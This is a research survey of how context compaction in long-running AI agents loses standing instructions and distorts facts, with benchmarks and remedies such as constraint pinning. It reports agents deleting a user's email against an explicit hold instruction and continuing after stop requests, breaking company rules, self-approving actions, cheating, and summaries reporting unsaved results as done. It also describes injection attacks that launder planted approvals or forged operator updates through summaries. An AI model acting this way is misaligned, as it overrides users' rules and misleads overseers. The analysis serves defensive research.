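Salle and colleagues give one explanation for both the steady scores and the missing rules. In these benchmarks, the goal is fixed, no user intervenes, and the agent's work is saved on disk. If the summary leaves a gap after a compaction, the agent needs to do little more than reread its code and test results. A feature requirement often survives in the code that already implements it, but a rule about what not to do leaves no such trace. If the user stated the rule once in conversation and the summary omits it, the agent can't recover it.

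The researchers did not test this directly, for example by removing the files. But it fits the results for GPT-5.3-Codex, which lost nothing on ProgramBench, where almost all of its progress is in files. They also cite an experiment in which GPT-5 with compaction scored 70.5 on BrowseComp-Plus, a web-search benchmark, and 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, where the answer depends on almost every line of the input.

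They also suggest that rules are lost first partly because a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs in order to continue, and it can continue without the rules, though not correctly. The summary therefore covers what to do next better than what the agent is allowed to do. Violations were too rare for the researchers to tell whether agents broke rules more often when the summary omitted them.

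### The first steps after a compaction

Even when an agent can recover lost information, doing so takes work that the final score does not show. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu et al., 2026) measures this work on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks by making program calls to simulated applications. The applications keep their state, so the agent can query them again for almost anything a summary omits. MiniMax-M3 did the tasks and wrote the summaries, using OpenClaw's compaction procedure with very small context limits of 2,000 to 16,000 tokens.

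For each of 590 compactions, the researchers restored the applications to their state at that moment. They then ran the agent forward for up to five actions, several times with the uncompacted recent history and several times with the new summary, for a total of 4,640 short runs. An action counted as blocked if the application returned an error, and as repeated if the agent had already made exactly the same call. At the first action after the compaction, the runs with a summary had on average 10.8 more blocked actions and 3.1 more repeated ones per hundred runs. The difference in repeated calls grew at the second action, and the runs with a summary continued to have more of both through the fifth.

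The agent may first act on a wrong idea of its progress, hit an error, and then query the applications again to check what it has done. Another experiment is consistent with this. Min and colleagues took the last decision of each run, when the agent should finish, and sampled its next action with three contexts. At the 2,000-token limit, the agent finished in 44.6% of samples with a summary, 66.6% with the full history, and 77.2% with plain truncation. The latest exchanges show that the work is complete, but the summary often fails to convey this.

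They also measured how far the agent's choice of next action was from the choice it would make with the full history, on a scale from 0 (the same distribution of actions) to 1 (no overlap). The distance was 0.149 when the context held the old summary and the newest exchanges word for word, 0.233 when the compactor had folded those exchanges into an updated summary, and 0.289 when the context omitted them. By this measure, summarizing the newest exchanges removed more than half of their effect on the agent's next action.

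Compaction also makes agents less consistent. As the context limit shrank, the share of tasks the agent solved in both of two runs fell faster than the share it solved in at least one. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) reports the same pattern for MiniMax-M3 and GPT-5.6 Luna over three runs. Most compactions in that study added a little work, but a small number did severe damage, so an average over all compactions can understate the harm to individual runs.

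The context limits in these AppWorld experiments are a small fraction of those used in practice. In the experiments, OpenClaw's procedure also keeps only one recent exchange word for word, whereas Pi keeps about 20,000 tokens. The increase in blocked and repeated actions could therefore be much smaller in an ordinary coding session.

### Checking a summary before the agent relies on it

If a few bad summaries cause most of the damage, a harness could try to catch them. But once the agent has resumed from a summary, its actions are based on that summary and can't reveal its errors. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem in Slipstream by letting the agent keep working on the full context while a second call writes the summary. The agent takes its next few steps without having seen the summary, and a judge, by default the same model as the agent, compares those steps with the summary.

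The judge checks whether the summary contains the facts and constraints that those steps used, and whether it supports the same plan. If the summary scores at least 7 out of 10, the harness adopts it together with the new steps. Otherwise, the harness repairs it using the judge's diagnosis. In one search task, the agent was looking for a first name that fitted a chain of clues and had partly confirmed Tom, the right answer. The summary listed only Declan and Brian as candidates still to check, and the agent never returned to Tom. From the full context, the agent would have checked Tom first, so the judge could detect the omission. About 90% of the compaction failures in the study were omissions of this kind.

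Chen and colleagues tested Slipstream, which writes the summary in the background and has a judge check it, against the usual method, in which the agent waits for the summary. They used two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Seed-OSS-36B. Slipstream was more accurate in all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and threshold, by 2.6 to 8.8 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 1.3 to 4.6 on BrowseComp. Running the summary in the background without the judge barely improved accuracy, so the check accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Much smaller judges, with two or three billion parameters, did nearly as well. Slipstream also cut the time per task by 11.3% to 39.7%.

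The check covers only the steps that the agent takes while the summary is in progress, on average 2.1 in BrowseComp and 3.7 in SWE-bench Verified. Most errors that affect the agent's behavior show up that early. In SWE-bench Verified, 88% of first visible errors appeared within three steps. But the check would miss the omission of an instruction that becomes relevant an hour later. Both benchmarks contain few such instructions, so the gains may not carry over to sessions in which users set rules as they go. The models are also small, and the harness compacted at only 4,000 to 8,000 tokens on SWE-bench Verified.

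Min and colleagues also judged summaries by the agent's next actions, but did so to improve the summarization prompt in advance. Their method, TRACE, had the compactor write three summaries at each of twelve compactions. It scored each summary by how many blocked and repeated actions it added, and gave the best and worst to a model that proposed new prompts. The researchers kept the prompt with which the agent solved the largest number of tasks twice in two runs. On 168 AppWorld test tasks with a limit of 4,096 tokens, MiniMax-M3 reached 77.1% accuracy with the new prompt and 71.4% with OpenClaw's. With its full history it reached 85.7%.

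With the same prompt, another model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, reached 84.5% accuracy, compared with 46.1% with OpenClaw's prompt and 82.7% with the full history. It solved 79.2% of tasks on both attempts with the new prompt and 73.8% with the full history. The advantage over the full history is small and comes from one model and two runs per task, but the gap between the two prompts is large. Much of the harm from summaries in these tests may therefore come from poor instructions, which are easy to change.

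Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, instead check the summary against what came before it. They first analyzed 667 OpenClaw summaries from AppWorld runs with GPT-5.6 Luna. A decision model, which outputs only a probability, estimated whether each of the 26,881 entries had a source in the applications' output or the previous summary. It estimated that 17.9% had none. The share was 3.4% for exact identifiers, 67.7% for open to-dos and 86.1% for pending user requests. In 29 of the 35 failed runs that the researchers traced, the agent caused the failure by carrying out a specific summary entry. In one of those 29, the user wanted to send a friend the movie titles that the friend had asked for. The summary recorded the task as sending the movie list, and the agent sent every title it had found.

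Source-judged compaction deletes each entry that the decision model judges to have no source and leaves the others exactly as written. The agent and the summarizer stay the same. On AppWorld and OfficeBench, a set of tasks with documents, spreadsheets and email, the method raised the share of tasks solved in all three runs by 2.1% to 8.9%, depending on the benchmark and the model. It did not increase the agent's token use.

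The percentages for to-dos and user requests overstate how often summaries are wrong. Min and Chen do not count the user's original request as a source, because the agent still has it word for word after compaction. An entry that correctly restates the request is therefore counted as unsupported, and the decision model also errs toward calling entries unsupported. Deleting such entries is harmless in AppWorld, where the user sends only one message. In an interactive session, the method would have to treat the user's later messages as sources too, or it could delete instructions that summaries already tend to lose.

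### Clearing old output instead of summarizing it

A harness can also free up context without having a model write anything, which avoids invented entries. In 2025, Lindenbauer and colleagues compared summarization with observation masking, in which the harness replaces tool outputs older than a fixed number of turns with a placeholder. According to Salle and colleagues, agents using masking solved as many SWE-bench Verified tasks as agents using summarization, at lower cost. Both methods kept the original instructions in the context, so neither could remove the task's rules. The runs were also much shorter than those in the 2026 studies.

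Work since then suggests that clearing is a good first measure but does not replace summaries in longer tasks. Salle and colleagues tested a variant that keeps about 40,000 tokens of recent tool output, clears the rest and summarizes only when that is not enough. Its PaperBench scores were close to those of summarization alone for all the models. Anthropic reported a 29% improvement on a search evaluation from clearing tool results alone, but the test was internal.

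In Min and colleagues' first set of tasks, truncation matched or slightly beat summaries at limits of 4,000 tokens and above. On the test tasks, the result depended on difficulty. At a limit of 4,096 tokens, MiniMax-M3 solved 92.1% of easy tasks with truncation and 87.7% with OpenClaw's summaries. On hard tasks, it solved 33.3% with truncation and 60.3% with summaries. Longer tasks need facts from further back, which truncation has deleted.

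Min and Chen's comparison includes Fast-Jev, a more selective method that uses the same decision model to choose which past tool calls and outputs to keep, and writes no summary. The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna on the 168 AppWorld test tasks, each run three times, before any source-judged pruning.

| Method | Accuracy | Solved in all three runs | Steps per task | Longest context, in tokens |
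|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 84.1% | 78.6% | 12.1 | 12,530 |
| OpenClaw summary | 76.8% | 64.3% | 18.6 | 9,630 |
| Fast-Jev, selected tool calls | 74.8% | 61.9% | 22.4 | 9,630 |
| LLMLingua-2, deletion of single tokens | 71.4% | 61.3% | 19.2 | 10,530 |
| Truncation | 53.2% | 45.2% | 30.0 | 7,140 |

Selecting which tool calls to keep came within about two points of summarizing, a difference that may be noise. But the agent needed more steps with selected tool calls, perhaps because it had to work out from raw output what a summary would have included. Neither method performed as well as keeping the full history.

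### When compaction saves more than it costs

With OpenClaw's summaries, the longest context on AppWorld was 23% shorter than with the full history, but the agent took 54% more steps and solved fewer tasks. Each extra step is another call that reads the context, and writing the summaries takes more calls, so total token use may not fall at all. The full history peaked at about 12,500 tokens, which a modern model can easily handle, so there was no need to compact it.

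Compaction also takes time. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it accounted for 26% to 44% of the running time when the agent had to wait for each summary. Those tests used low thresholds, so the agent compacted often. In general, a lower threshold keeps each context shorter but adds pauses and creates more chances to lose information.

Summarizing helps most clearly when the context is full of failed attempts. In search tasks, it kept Xia and colleagues' agents from giving up early. A search agent can continue from a few findings and a list of what it has ruled out, and it can reopen the web pages if needed. Compaction also made the search agents that Li and colleagues tested cheaper to run.

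In 2026 results on long coding tasks, GPT-5.4 could compact fifteen times in a run without a measurable loss on PaperBench or ProgramBench, so developers can choose the compaction threshold for such tasks mainly for cost and speed. This depends on the work being saved in files, so anything the user said only in conversation needs separate protection. A harness can keep the original instructions outside the text it summarizes, as Claude Code does with its project file and Inspect does with the original input.

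## How standing instructions get lost

A standing instruction is a rule that a user or operator intends to apply for the rest of the session, such as "do not delete anything without asking". The agent obeys it while the text is in its context. If the next summary records the task but not the rule, the agent continues the task and may eventually do something the rule forbids. No error appears when the rule is lost, so the user may not find out until the agent has done damage.

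### The emptied inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, reported such a case in February 2026. Her OpenClaw agent was already archiving old email in some of her accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director*. She told it to check another inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent began deleting the inbox. Willison (2026), who reposted her account, describes screenshots of the agent running commands to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on its keep list. Yue told it to stop three times in three minutes, then ran to the computer and killed the processes.

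She said the real inbox, unlike the small test inbox she had used for weeks, was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the post drew close to ten million views. Her diagnosis is plausible but unconfirmed. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a later post in which she said she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed one and had not worked that part out. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after she told it to stop, unless those messages reached the model late.

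Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, turned the incident into an experiment. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, a mailbox of 460 emails and tools to list, read and delete them. The user asked it to go through the whole inbox and suggest deletions, but added "don't act until I tell you to". The mailbox was about 157,000 tokens long, and the harness compacted the context when it passed 100,000, using Pi's summarization prompt, which has a section for constraints and preferences. A scripted user then told the agent to keep going but never authorized a deletion.

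The researchers took 20 runs up to the compaction and resumed each one with five different phrasings of "keep going", which gave 100 sessions. The agent deleted no emails before the compaction in any of the 20 runs, but it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 resumed sessions. In one, the summary had turned the request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent deleted ten. Only 25 of the sessions resumed from a summary that kept the rule. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%), compared with 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had left the rule out (37%).

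These sessions are not fully independent, because each group of five shares a summary. The experiment also didn't test the agent continuing past 100,000 tokens with its full history, so it can't show how many deletions would have happened without summarization.

### Violations with the rule in view and after compaction

*Governance Decay* (Shiyang Chen, 2026) makes that comparison, but with much shorter histories. In each session of its benchmark, ConstraintRot, the agent gets a rule, works through many harmless steps, and then gets a request whose natural completion would break the rule. The request includes everything the agent needs, so it can't refuse for lack of information. A program checks the agent's final tool call for the forbidden effect, such as an email recipient outside the company. Each model ran nine tasks three times under each condition, for 27 runs per model and condition.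 The table shows the percentage of runs that broke the rule.

| Model | No rule given | Rule in the full history | After one compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37 | 0 | 59 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48 | 0 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56 | 0 | 41 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 0 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 0 | 19 |
| Gemini-3.5-flash | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 47 | 0 | 30 |

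The first column shows how often the agent takes the action when no rule forbids it. Most of the tasks are ordinary office requests, so taking the action is helpful. An agent that has lost its rule should behave roughly as if it had never had one, so the pooled 30% is better compared with 47% than with 100%.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 broke the rule more often after compaction than when given no rule. Chen suggests that the summary makes the pending task look normal while discarding the rule. But DeepSeek broke the rule in 16 runs after compaction and 10 with no rule, a difference that could be due to chance. The rise from zero violations is much better supported. In a larger experiment with five of the models and 54 runs per condition, the rise was 37 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 31 to 43.

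Chen deliberately kept the summaries short. When he lowered the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and the violation rate rose from 7% to 28%. Production summaries often run to thousands of tokens, so the headline rate probably overstates the effect of one compaction in an ordinary session. But long sessions compact repeatedly, and in his tests the violation rate reached 78% after four rounds.

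### Removing and restoring the rule

A language-model judge checked whether the rule was still present in 405 compacted contexts from five models, some from sessions with adversarial text. Agents broke the rule in 38% of the 315 cases where it was missing and in none of the 90 where it remained. This alone does not show that losing the rule causes violations, because a summarizer that drops rules may also describe the task worse, or the agent may already have been ignoring the rule. Salle and colleagues found that cheating in their ProgramBench runs began before the first compaction. They suggest that an agent in the middle of a forbidden action has little reason to restate the rule against it.

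Chen tested whether leaving a rule out of a summary makes an agent break it. He gave GLM-5.1 two versions of the same summary, one with the rule and one without. The agent broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it and in none when the summary included it. The versions were otherwise identical, so the missing rule must have caused the violations. GLM-5.1 also never broke the rule when it had the uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens.

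GLM-5.1 had no violations after its own compactions because its summaries tended to keep the rule. Chen tested this on the five tasks with company rules by having each of three models continue from its own summaries or another model's, with 15 runs per combination. The table shows the percentage of runs that broke the rule.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
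|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

When GLM was the agent and worked from another model's summary, it broke the rule in about half the runs. Chen concludes that the summarizer, not the agent, drives the failure. That goes slightly too far, since agents given the same DeepSeek summaries had violation rates ranging from 33% to 93%. But the choice of summarizer matters more in these results, and a developer who tests only how well the agent obeys rules would miss its effect.

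A history of 5,900 tokens is short for a modern agent, so the experiment doesn't rule out that models also follow rules less reliably in long contexts without compaction. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, found that models increasingly break "do not" rules as a conversation goes on but keep following "do" rules. For Qwen 3.5, compliance with one prohibition fell from 60% at turn 5 to 10% at turn 25, while compliance with the other four stayed at 90% or higher.

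### Why company rules suffer more than trained norms

Five of Chen's nine tasks use rules that an organization might set for itself: no email to outside addresses, no purchases above $100, status reports only through a set channel, database work only in one region, and email only in English. The other four use norms that models often follow without being told, such as not deleting a production database or revealing a customer's social security number.

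Compaction raised violations of the company rules by 50 points on average and of the general norms by 6. The largest increases were for the language rule (67 points) and the email rule (62 points). Disclosing a social security number and disabling audit logs did not increase.

The difference depends on whether the model learned the rule in training. An agent trained not to leak personal data still refuses to leak it after the written rule is gone, because compaction doesn't change its weights. But training doesn't teach a model that this company forbids purchases above $100. Buying something for $140 is normally helpful, and the only reason against it is a sentence in the context. The experiment measures broken rules, so it doesn't show that summaries preserve general norms better. Summaries could drop both kinds of rule equally often, and only the loss of the company rule would change what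 the agent does.

This also makes the problem easy to overlook. In a safety test, a compacted agent would usually refuse to leak a password, but the same agent might already be sending contracts outside the company.

### How often summaries keep a rule

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark, ConPact, to measure the loss more broadly. It covers what they call side constraints, which are user instructions about how to carry out a task that stay in force until the user changes them or their scope ends. They wrote three rules for each of five types of constraint.

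| Type | What it governs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What the agent may do | Draft emails but let the user send them |
| Information | What it may reveal or pass to tools | Never write the user's phone number into a file |
| Process | How it reaches an answer | Always search the web before answering |
| Preference | Which of several valid options it picks | Use metric units |
| Output | The form of its replies | Reply only in bullet points |

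The researchers inserted each rule into the first user message of 50 histories in each of three scenarios (chat, tool use and research). Each history held about 100,000 tokens. A chat history joins about 128 separate ChatGPT conversations on related topics, a tool-use history joins about seven agent runs, and a research history is a single long run that follows one question. In the standard setting, the rule began with "For the rest of this session". Another language model judged whether the rule was still in the summary, and it agreed with a human annotator on all 50 summaries that both checked. The table gives the percentage of rules retained.

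| Method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last five turns only | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LLMLingua-2, deletion of single tokens | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic's prompt | 12.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic's prompt | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi's prompt | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
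| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi's prompt | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

GPT-5.4-mini was tested on 220,000-token histories and with fewer samples, so its rows are not directly comparable with the others. The choice of prompt made a large difference, for better or worse. Pi's prompt, which has a section for constraints, kept nearly every rule in the research runs but almost none in the chats.

Wang and colleagues report an average retention of 17%, or about 23% without the two methods that write no summary and keep essentially nothing. Salle and colleagues found that real Claude Code summaries kept 81% of what users had asked for. Several differences could account for the gap. Most of the summarizers in ConPact are small or medium-sized open models, and their summaries ran to only about 350 to 860 tokens. ConPact's rules also have nothing to do with the surrounding work, while a Claude Code user's constraints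 usually concern the code at hand. In a test closer to real use, Wang and colleagues took 126 constraints from actual GitHub issues and paired them with the coding runs that resolved those issues. No method kept more than 28.6% in that test.

Retention reached about 90% on tool-use histories of 10,000 tokens and fell as the histories grew to 100,000. The summaries stayed about the same length, so those of the longest histories had to cover ten times as much material. Compacting earlier might therefore help, but it also means compacting more often, and the researchers measured only single compactions.

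A rule's position in the history also affects whether the summary keeps it. With gpt-oss-120b and Pi's prompt, tool-use summaries kept 36% of the rules from the first user message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the latest message. The researchers attribute this to distance from the summarization request, which comes at the end. When they tested this by halving the history to 50,000 tokens, retention rose by 23 percentage points for rules in the first message and by one point for rules in the latest, as their explanation predicts.

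Users can make a rule slightly more likely to survive compaction. Calling a rule important raised retention with Pi's prompt from 24% to 38%, and saying that it applied to the whole session raised it to 36%. Doing both added nothing. Repeating the rule in other messages helped up to about ten repetitions, with little gain after that. Summaries kept process rules less often than any other type, which matches the real sessions, where instructions about how to work were often lost.

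### Whether a retained rule is a followed rule

To measure compliance, Wang and colleagues asked gpt-oss-120b a question with two possible answers, only one of which respected the rule. An agent that knows nothing of the rule will pick the right answer about half the time. They therefore measured how much of the possible improvement a summary preserves:

effective retention = (compliance after compaction − compliance without the rule) / (compliance with the rule placed after the summary − compliance without the rule)

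For gpt-oss-120b with Pi's prompt on the tool-use histories, this is (60.7 − 46.1) / (98.4 − 46.1), or 28%. The summaries kept 36% of the rules, so compliance rises with retention but not in exact proportion. In the research scenario, GPT-5.4-mini with Pi's prompt kept 98% of the rules, but compliance was 85.7%, compared with 99.0% when the rule came last.

Compliance was only 65.1% even with the complete, uncompacted tool-use history in view, including the rule word for word in the first message. By the same formula, that is an effective retention of about 36%. On these questions, much of the shortfall comes from the distance between the rule and the decision, and compaction with the best open summarizer adds comparatively little.

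In a more realistic test, compaction accounted for more of the failures and removed nearly all the effect of stating a rule. The researchers gave the model tools and let it act freely, testing six rules that show directly in behavior. The model complied in 27.8% of cases without the rule, 73.4% with the full history, 31.8% after compaction and 99.7% with the rule placed after the summary. These figures exclude responses that the judge could not classify.

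For constraints taken from GitHub issues, compliance was barely related to how many constraints were kept. LLMLingua-2 kept 0.8% of them and compliance was 80.2%, while the best summarizer kept 28.6% and compliance was 83.3%. The agents had done the work with the constraints in view, so the remaining history may have reflected them. Some constraints also probably required only what a careful programmer would do anyway.

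### Keeping rules outside the summary

The simplest remedy is a better summarization prompt. Wang and colleagues added a sentence to Anthropic's prompt that told the summarizer to state every lasting constraint explicitly. On the chat histories, this raised retention from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B. The summaries still left out most of the rules.

A harness can instead store rules where compaction won't change them. Chen put the same company rule in different parts of the context. Compaction raised violations by 50 points when the rule was a user instruction, 45 when it was a memory entry, 33 when it came from a tool, and not at all when it was in a system message that the harness preserved. After Yue's incident, her agent reported that it had written the approval rule into its memory. That rule helps only if the harness reloads the memory after each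 compaction.

Claude Code reloads its main project instruction file after a compaction, but not all the others. According to Anthropic, rules that apply only to certain files, and instruction files in subfolders, return only when the agent next reads a file they apply to. An agent that edits files in a subfolder with a shell command, without reading any there, could work without that subfolder's rules. Claude Code also reloads at most 5,000 tokens of each skill and 25,000 tokens of skills in total. It cuts off the end of longer skills, so a prohibition in the last paragraph may disappear.

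Chen's constraint pinning extends this protection to rules from any source. The harness copies each rule into a buffer that compaction leaves alone, inserts it word for word after every compaction, and checks that the new context still contains it. In the main experiment, this brought violations back to zero for all seven models and added about 47 tokens per compaction. Pinning did not make the agents overcautious. On permitted versions of the tasks, such as emailing a colleague inside the company, agents with pinned rules completed 99% of the actions, compared with 90% when the rule was in the ordinary history.

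Wang and colleagues' constraint extractor also finds the rules, using a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to check each user message for lasting instructions. The model includes an instruction only if it would clearly still apply if the user raised an unrelated question several turns later. The harness adds each new rule to a list and places the list after the summary at every compaction. The list held 90% to 95% of the rules in the three scenarios, and compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Processing a 100,000-token chat with 257 user messages took at most 13 seconds.

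That test suits the extractor well because the standard rules begin with a statement that they apply for the rest of the session. An instruction like Yue's "Don't action until I tell you to" is harder to catch because it belongs to one request about one inbox, and the extractor's prompt excludes instructions that concern only the current task. The reported retention also shows how many rules the extractor missed, but not how often it recorded a passing request as a permanent rule.

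Agents can break a rule even when it reaches the new context. When Wang and colleagues repeated "don't act until I tell you to" in the first message after the compaction, the inbox agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions, down from 30. In one session it wrote its own statement of approval and acted on it, and in another it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. The summary was unchanged, so the repeated rule conflicted with it wherever it described deletion as the task. Pinning worked perfectly for Chen's agents, perhaps because they faced a single decision with the rule in plain view.

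Rules that change are another difficulty. One of Wang and colleagues' examples tells the agent not to ask before running commands, and another tells it to show each command and wait. A user could reasonably give the first instruction and then, after a mistake, the second. The extractor removes duplicates but has no step for deleting a rule that the user has revoked, so both would remain on the list and the model would have to work out which one applies.

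Pinning has a similar weakness with rules from an operator. Chen placed a forged operator update in the recent turns, worded as a replacement for the pinned policies, and agents broke the pinned rule in 17% of runs. Adding a note that nothing in the conversation could override the pinned rule reduced this only to 10%. Genuine and forged updates reach the model as the same kind of text. Chen concludes that operators need a separate channel for changing rules, one that text in the context cannot imitate.

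Both methods also work only for rules that someone has stated. If a user twice reverts the agent's changes to a configuration file, a human assistant would probably leave the file alone. Chen excludes implied rules from pinning, and the extractor's instructions tell it to ignore one-off corrections.

For actions that are hard to undo, the harness can enforce the rule itself. In the inbox experiment, the delete tool ran without an approval step. If the harness had required the user's approval for each deletion, the emails would have been safe whatever the summary contained. Compaction also doesn't affect hooks in Claude Code, which are programs the harness runs at fixed points, because they are code and not text in the context. *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) combines such enforcement with control over which policies reach the model. Repeating the active policies word for word,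 with a check beforehand, did as well as the paper's more elaborate method, as long as the policies fit in the context. A monitor can block only violations that someone can express as a formal rule. The model must still judge whether a requested cleanup is authorized for a particular customer's record, and it needs the policy in its context to do so.

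## How errors and planted text enter the summary

A compaction summary can also contain things that never happened. Before compaction, the model can judge how far to trust a statement partly by where it appears. A command's output follows the command, the user's wishes are in the user's messages, and the model's guesses are in its own reasoning. The summarizer rewrites all of this as a single account. The sentence "the tests pass" in a summary may come from a test run, a comment in a file or the model's expectation, and the wording is the same in every case.

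The model that continues the work no longer has the original messages it would need to check the summary. *Beyond Compaction* (2026), which proposes removing old messages without summarizing them, lists the inability to detect errors from the compacted context alone as one of the main weaknesses of summaries.

### Guesses that become facts

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often summaries distort what they keep. They took 200 search, coding and office tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, and stopped one successful run of each partway through. One of twelve models then shortened the history to about a tenth of its length, and the agent continued from that summary with only as many further actions as the original run had needed. It completed 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with the best summarizer, Claude Opus 5.

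For each history, GPT-5.6 Sol then listed the pieces of information the agent needed to continue, about 28 on average, and looked for them in the summary. The summaries preserved 69.1% of the pieces, omitted 25.3% and distorted 5.6%.

Distortion is much rarer than omission, but one form, which the researchers call premature commitment, was common among the failed runs. In this error, the summarizer states an open hypothesis as a settled conclusion without new evidence. It appeared in 56.7% of the failed runs that ended early and in 46.0% of those that ran out of actions. In one search task, all twelve summaries kept the central fact, and whether a run succeeded quickly or ran out of actions depended on how settled the summarizer had made that fact look.

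These percentages cover only failed runs, so premature commitment may be nearly as common in runs that succeeded. A language model wrote the annotations, and the researchers checked only some of them by hand.

Compaction prompts encourage this kind of error. Min and Chen collected 29 prompts from widely used agent systems and found that 21 of them ask for decisions or next steps. The history often doesn't contain a next step, so the summarizer has to work one out. Each summary had about four decisions or to-dos without a source, and only about a fifth of these reappeared in the following summary, so the summarizer was inventing new ones at each compaction.

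In one of their tasks, the user asked for a copy of yesterday's habit log "except I did not meditate today". The log records a yes or a no for each habit, so the agent should have changed the answer for meditation to no. But the summarizer recorded a decision to leave meditation out. The agent deleted the line, and the task failed in two of three runs. The developers of Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, try to prevent such mistakes by telling the model, in a notice before each summary, to treat it "as background reference, NOT as active instructions".

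### The killed script

*Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) traces one error from a terminal window into two later conversations. On 11 July 2026, its author was using Claude Code to run a Python script that sent a list of queries to an outside service and collected the answers for an output file.

1. The first two queries, A1 and A2, succeeded, and their results appeared in the terminal.
2. The system's time limit stopped the script before it had saved those results. The script ended with exit code 143, which marks a process that received an order to terminate.
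3. Claude Code compacted the session. The summary listed A1 and A2 as completed and gave values from their results.
4. A new session, which ran Claude Opus 4.6 where the old one had run Opus 4.7, started from this summary and treated the values as confirmed data.
5. The author mentioned the results in a separate Claude chat, and neither the author nor the chat model questioned them.
6. The author then opened the output file. It contained 11 attempts, and all of them had failed.

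The paper's subtitle describes this as fabricating results, which is too strong. The summarizer copied the values for A1 and A2 from real output that the service had returned. The error was in reporting that the work was complete and the results were safe. The author compares this to a database, which does not count a transaction as done until the record is in permanent storage, even if the result has already appeared on screen. The paper doesn't explain how a script that stopped before saving left a file with 11 failed attempts. If the file came from a different run, it is weaker evidence about A1 and A2 than the author assumes.

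This case shows that the error can occur in a current product, and that two model versions and an attentive user can all accept it. A single case can't establish how often the error happens, and this one can't establish that compaction caused it, because the author did not put the same questions to a model that still had the full history. Another failure from the same two days suggests that the model might have made the mistake even without compaction. The model reported that a database was working because no error had appeared in its context, although synchronization had been failing silently for twenty days.

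Compaction probably made the mistake harder to correct. A model with the full history could have looked back at the terminal output and seen that the script never finished, but the new session had only the summary. Claude Code's nine-part summary prompt asks for errors and open problems, but not for unverified results.

The author calls the failure reproducible and gives steps for reproducing it, but does not report any repeated trials. In the author's comparison, Codex checked the saved files and got the answer right, but this was a single short test, and the author has since deleted its records.

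### Text that changes its author

A summary can lose provenance, the record of who or what a piece of text came from, even when every fact is correct. For example, a web page may recommend a setting, and the summary may list that setting among the user's preferences. The agent then has a new reason to follow the page's advice.

Someone who controls a page or file that the agent reads can exploit this. In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) tested nine open-source coding agents for this weakness. He works for Pixee, a security company with an interest in finding such flaws, but he released his code and data and reported the problem to the affected developers before publishing.

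Dabirsiaghi planted a false statement that the user had already approved a certain command, then ran the real summarization prompt from each of nine harnesses five times with each of three models. A language model judged whether each summary presented the approval as the user's own. The result depended on how the harness passes the conversation to the summarizer. Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Continue pass it as separate messages, with each message's author in a field that message text can't change. The other five turn the conversation into one long text, in which the labels showing who wrote what are also just text.

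He then tested whether an agent would act on the false approval, using a simple one he had written that could run commands without asking. The command was harmless and ran in an isolated container.

| Harness | Passes on separate messages | False approval recorded as the user's | Agent ran the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi | No | 15 of 15 | 2 of 5 |
| OpenCode | No | 15 of 15 | 1 of 5 |
| Aider | No | 15 of 15 | 1 of 5 |
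| OpenHands | No | 14 of 15 | 4 of 5 |
| Cline | No | 13 of 15 | 1 of 5 |
| Codex | Yes | 0 of 15 | 0 of 9 |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | 0 of 15 | 0 of 9 |
| Qwen Code | Yes | 0 of 15 | Not tested |
| Continue | Yes | 0 of 15 | Not tested |

The last column gives results from long sessions for the first five harnesses and from shorter ones for Codex and Gemini CLI. For OpenCode, Aider, OpenHands and Cline, Dabirsiaghi made sure the false approval was in the summary, so those figures measure only how the agent responded to it. In otherwise identical control sessions without the planted text, no summary recorded an approval and no agent ran the command.

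The four harnesses that pass on separate messages did not always drop the planted text. Codex's summaries usually contained it, but described it as something the agent had read in a document. The Codex tests used the local prompt from its published code, so they don't cover the encrypted summaries that OpenAI's service now produces. Claude Code was not among the nine harnesses tested.

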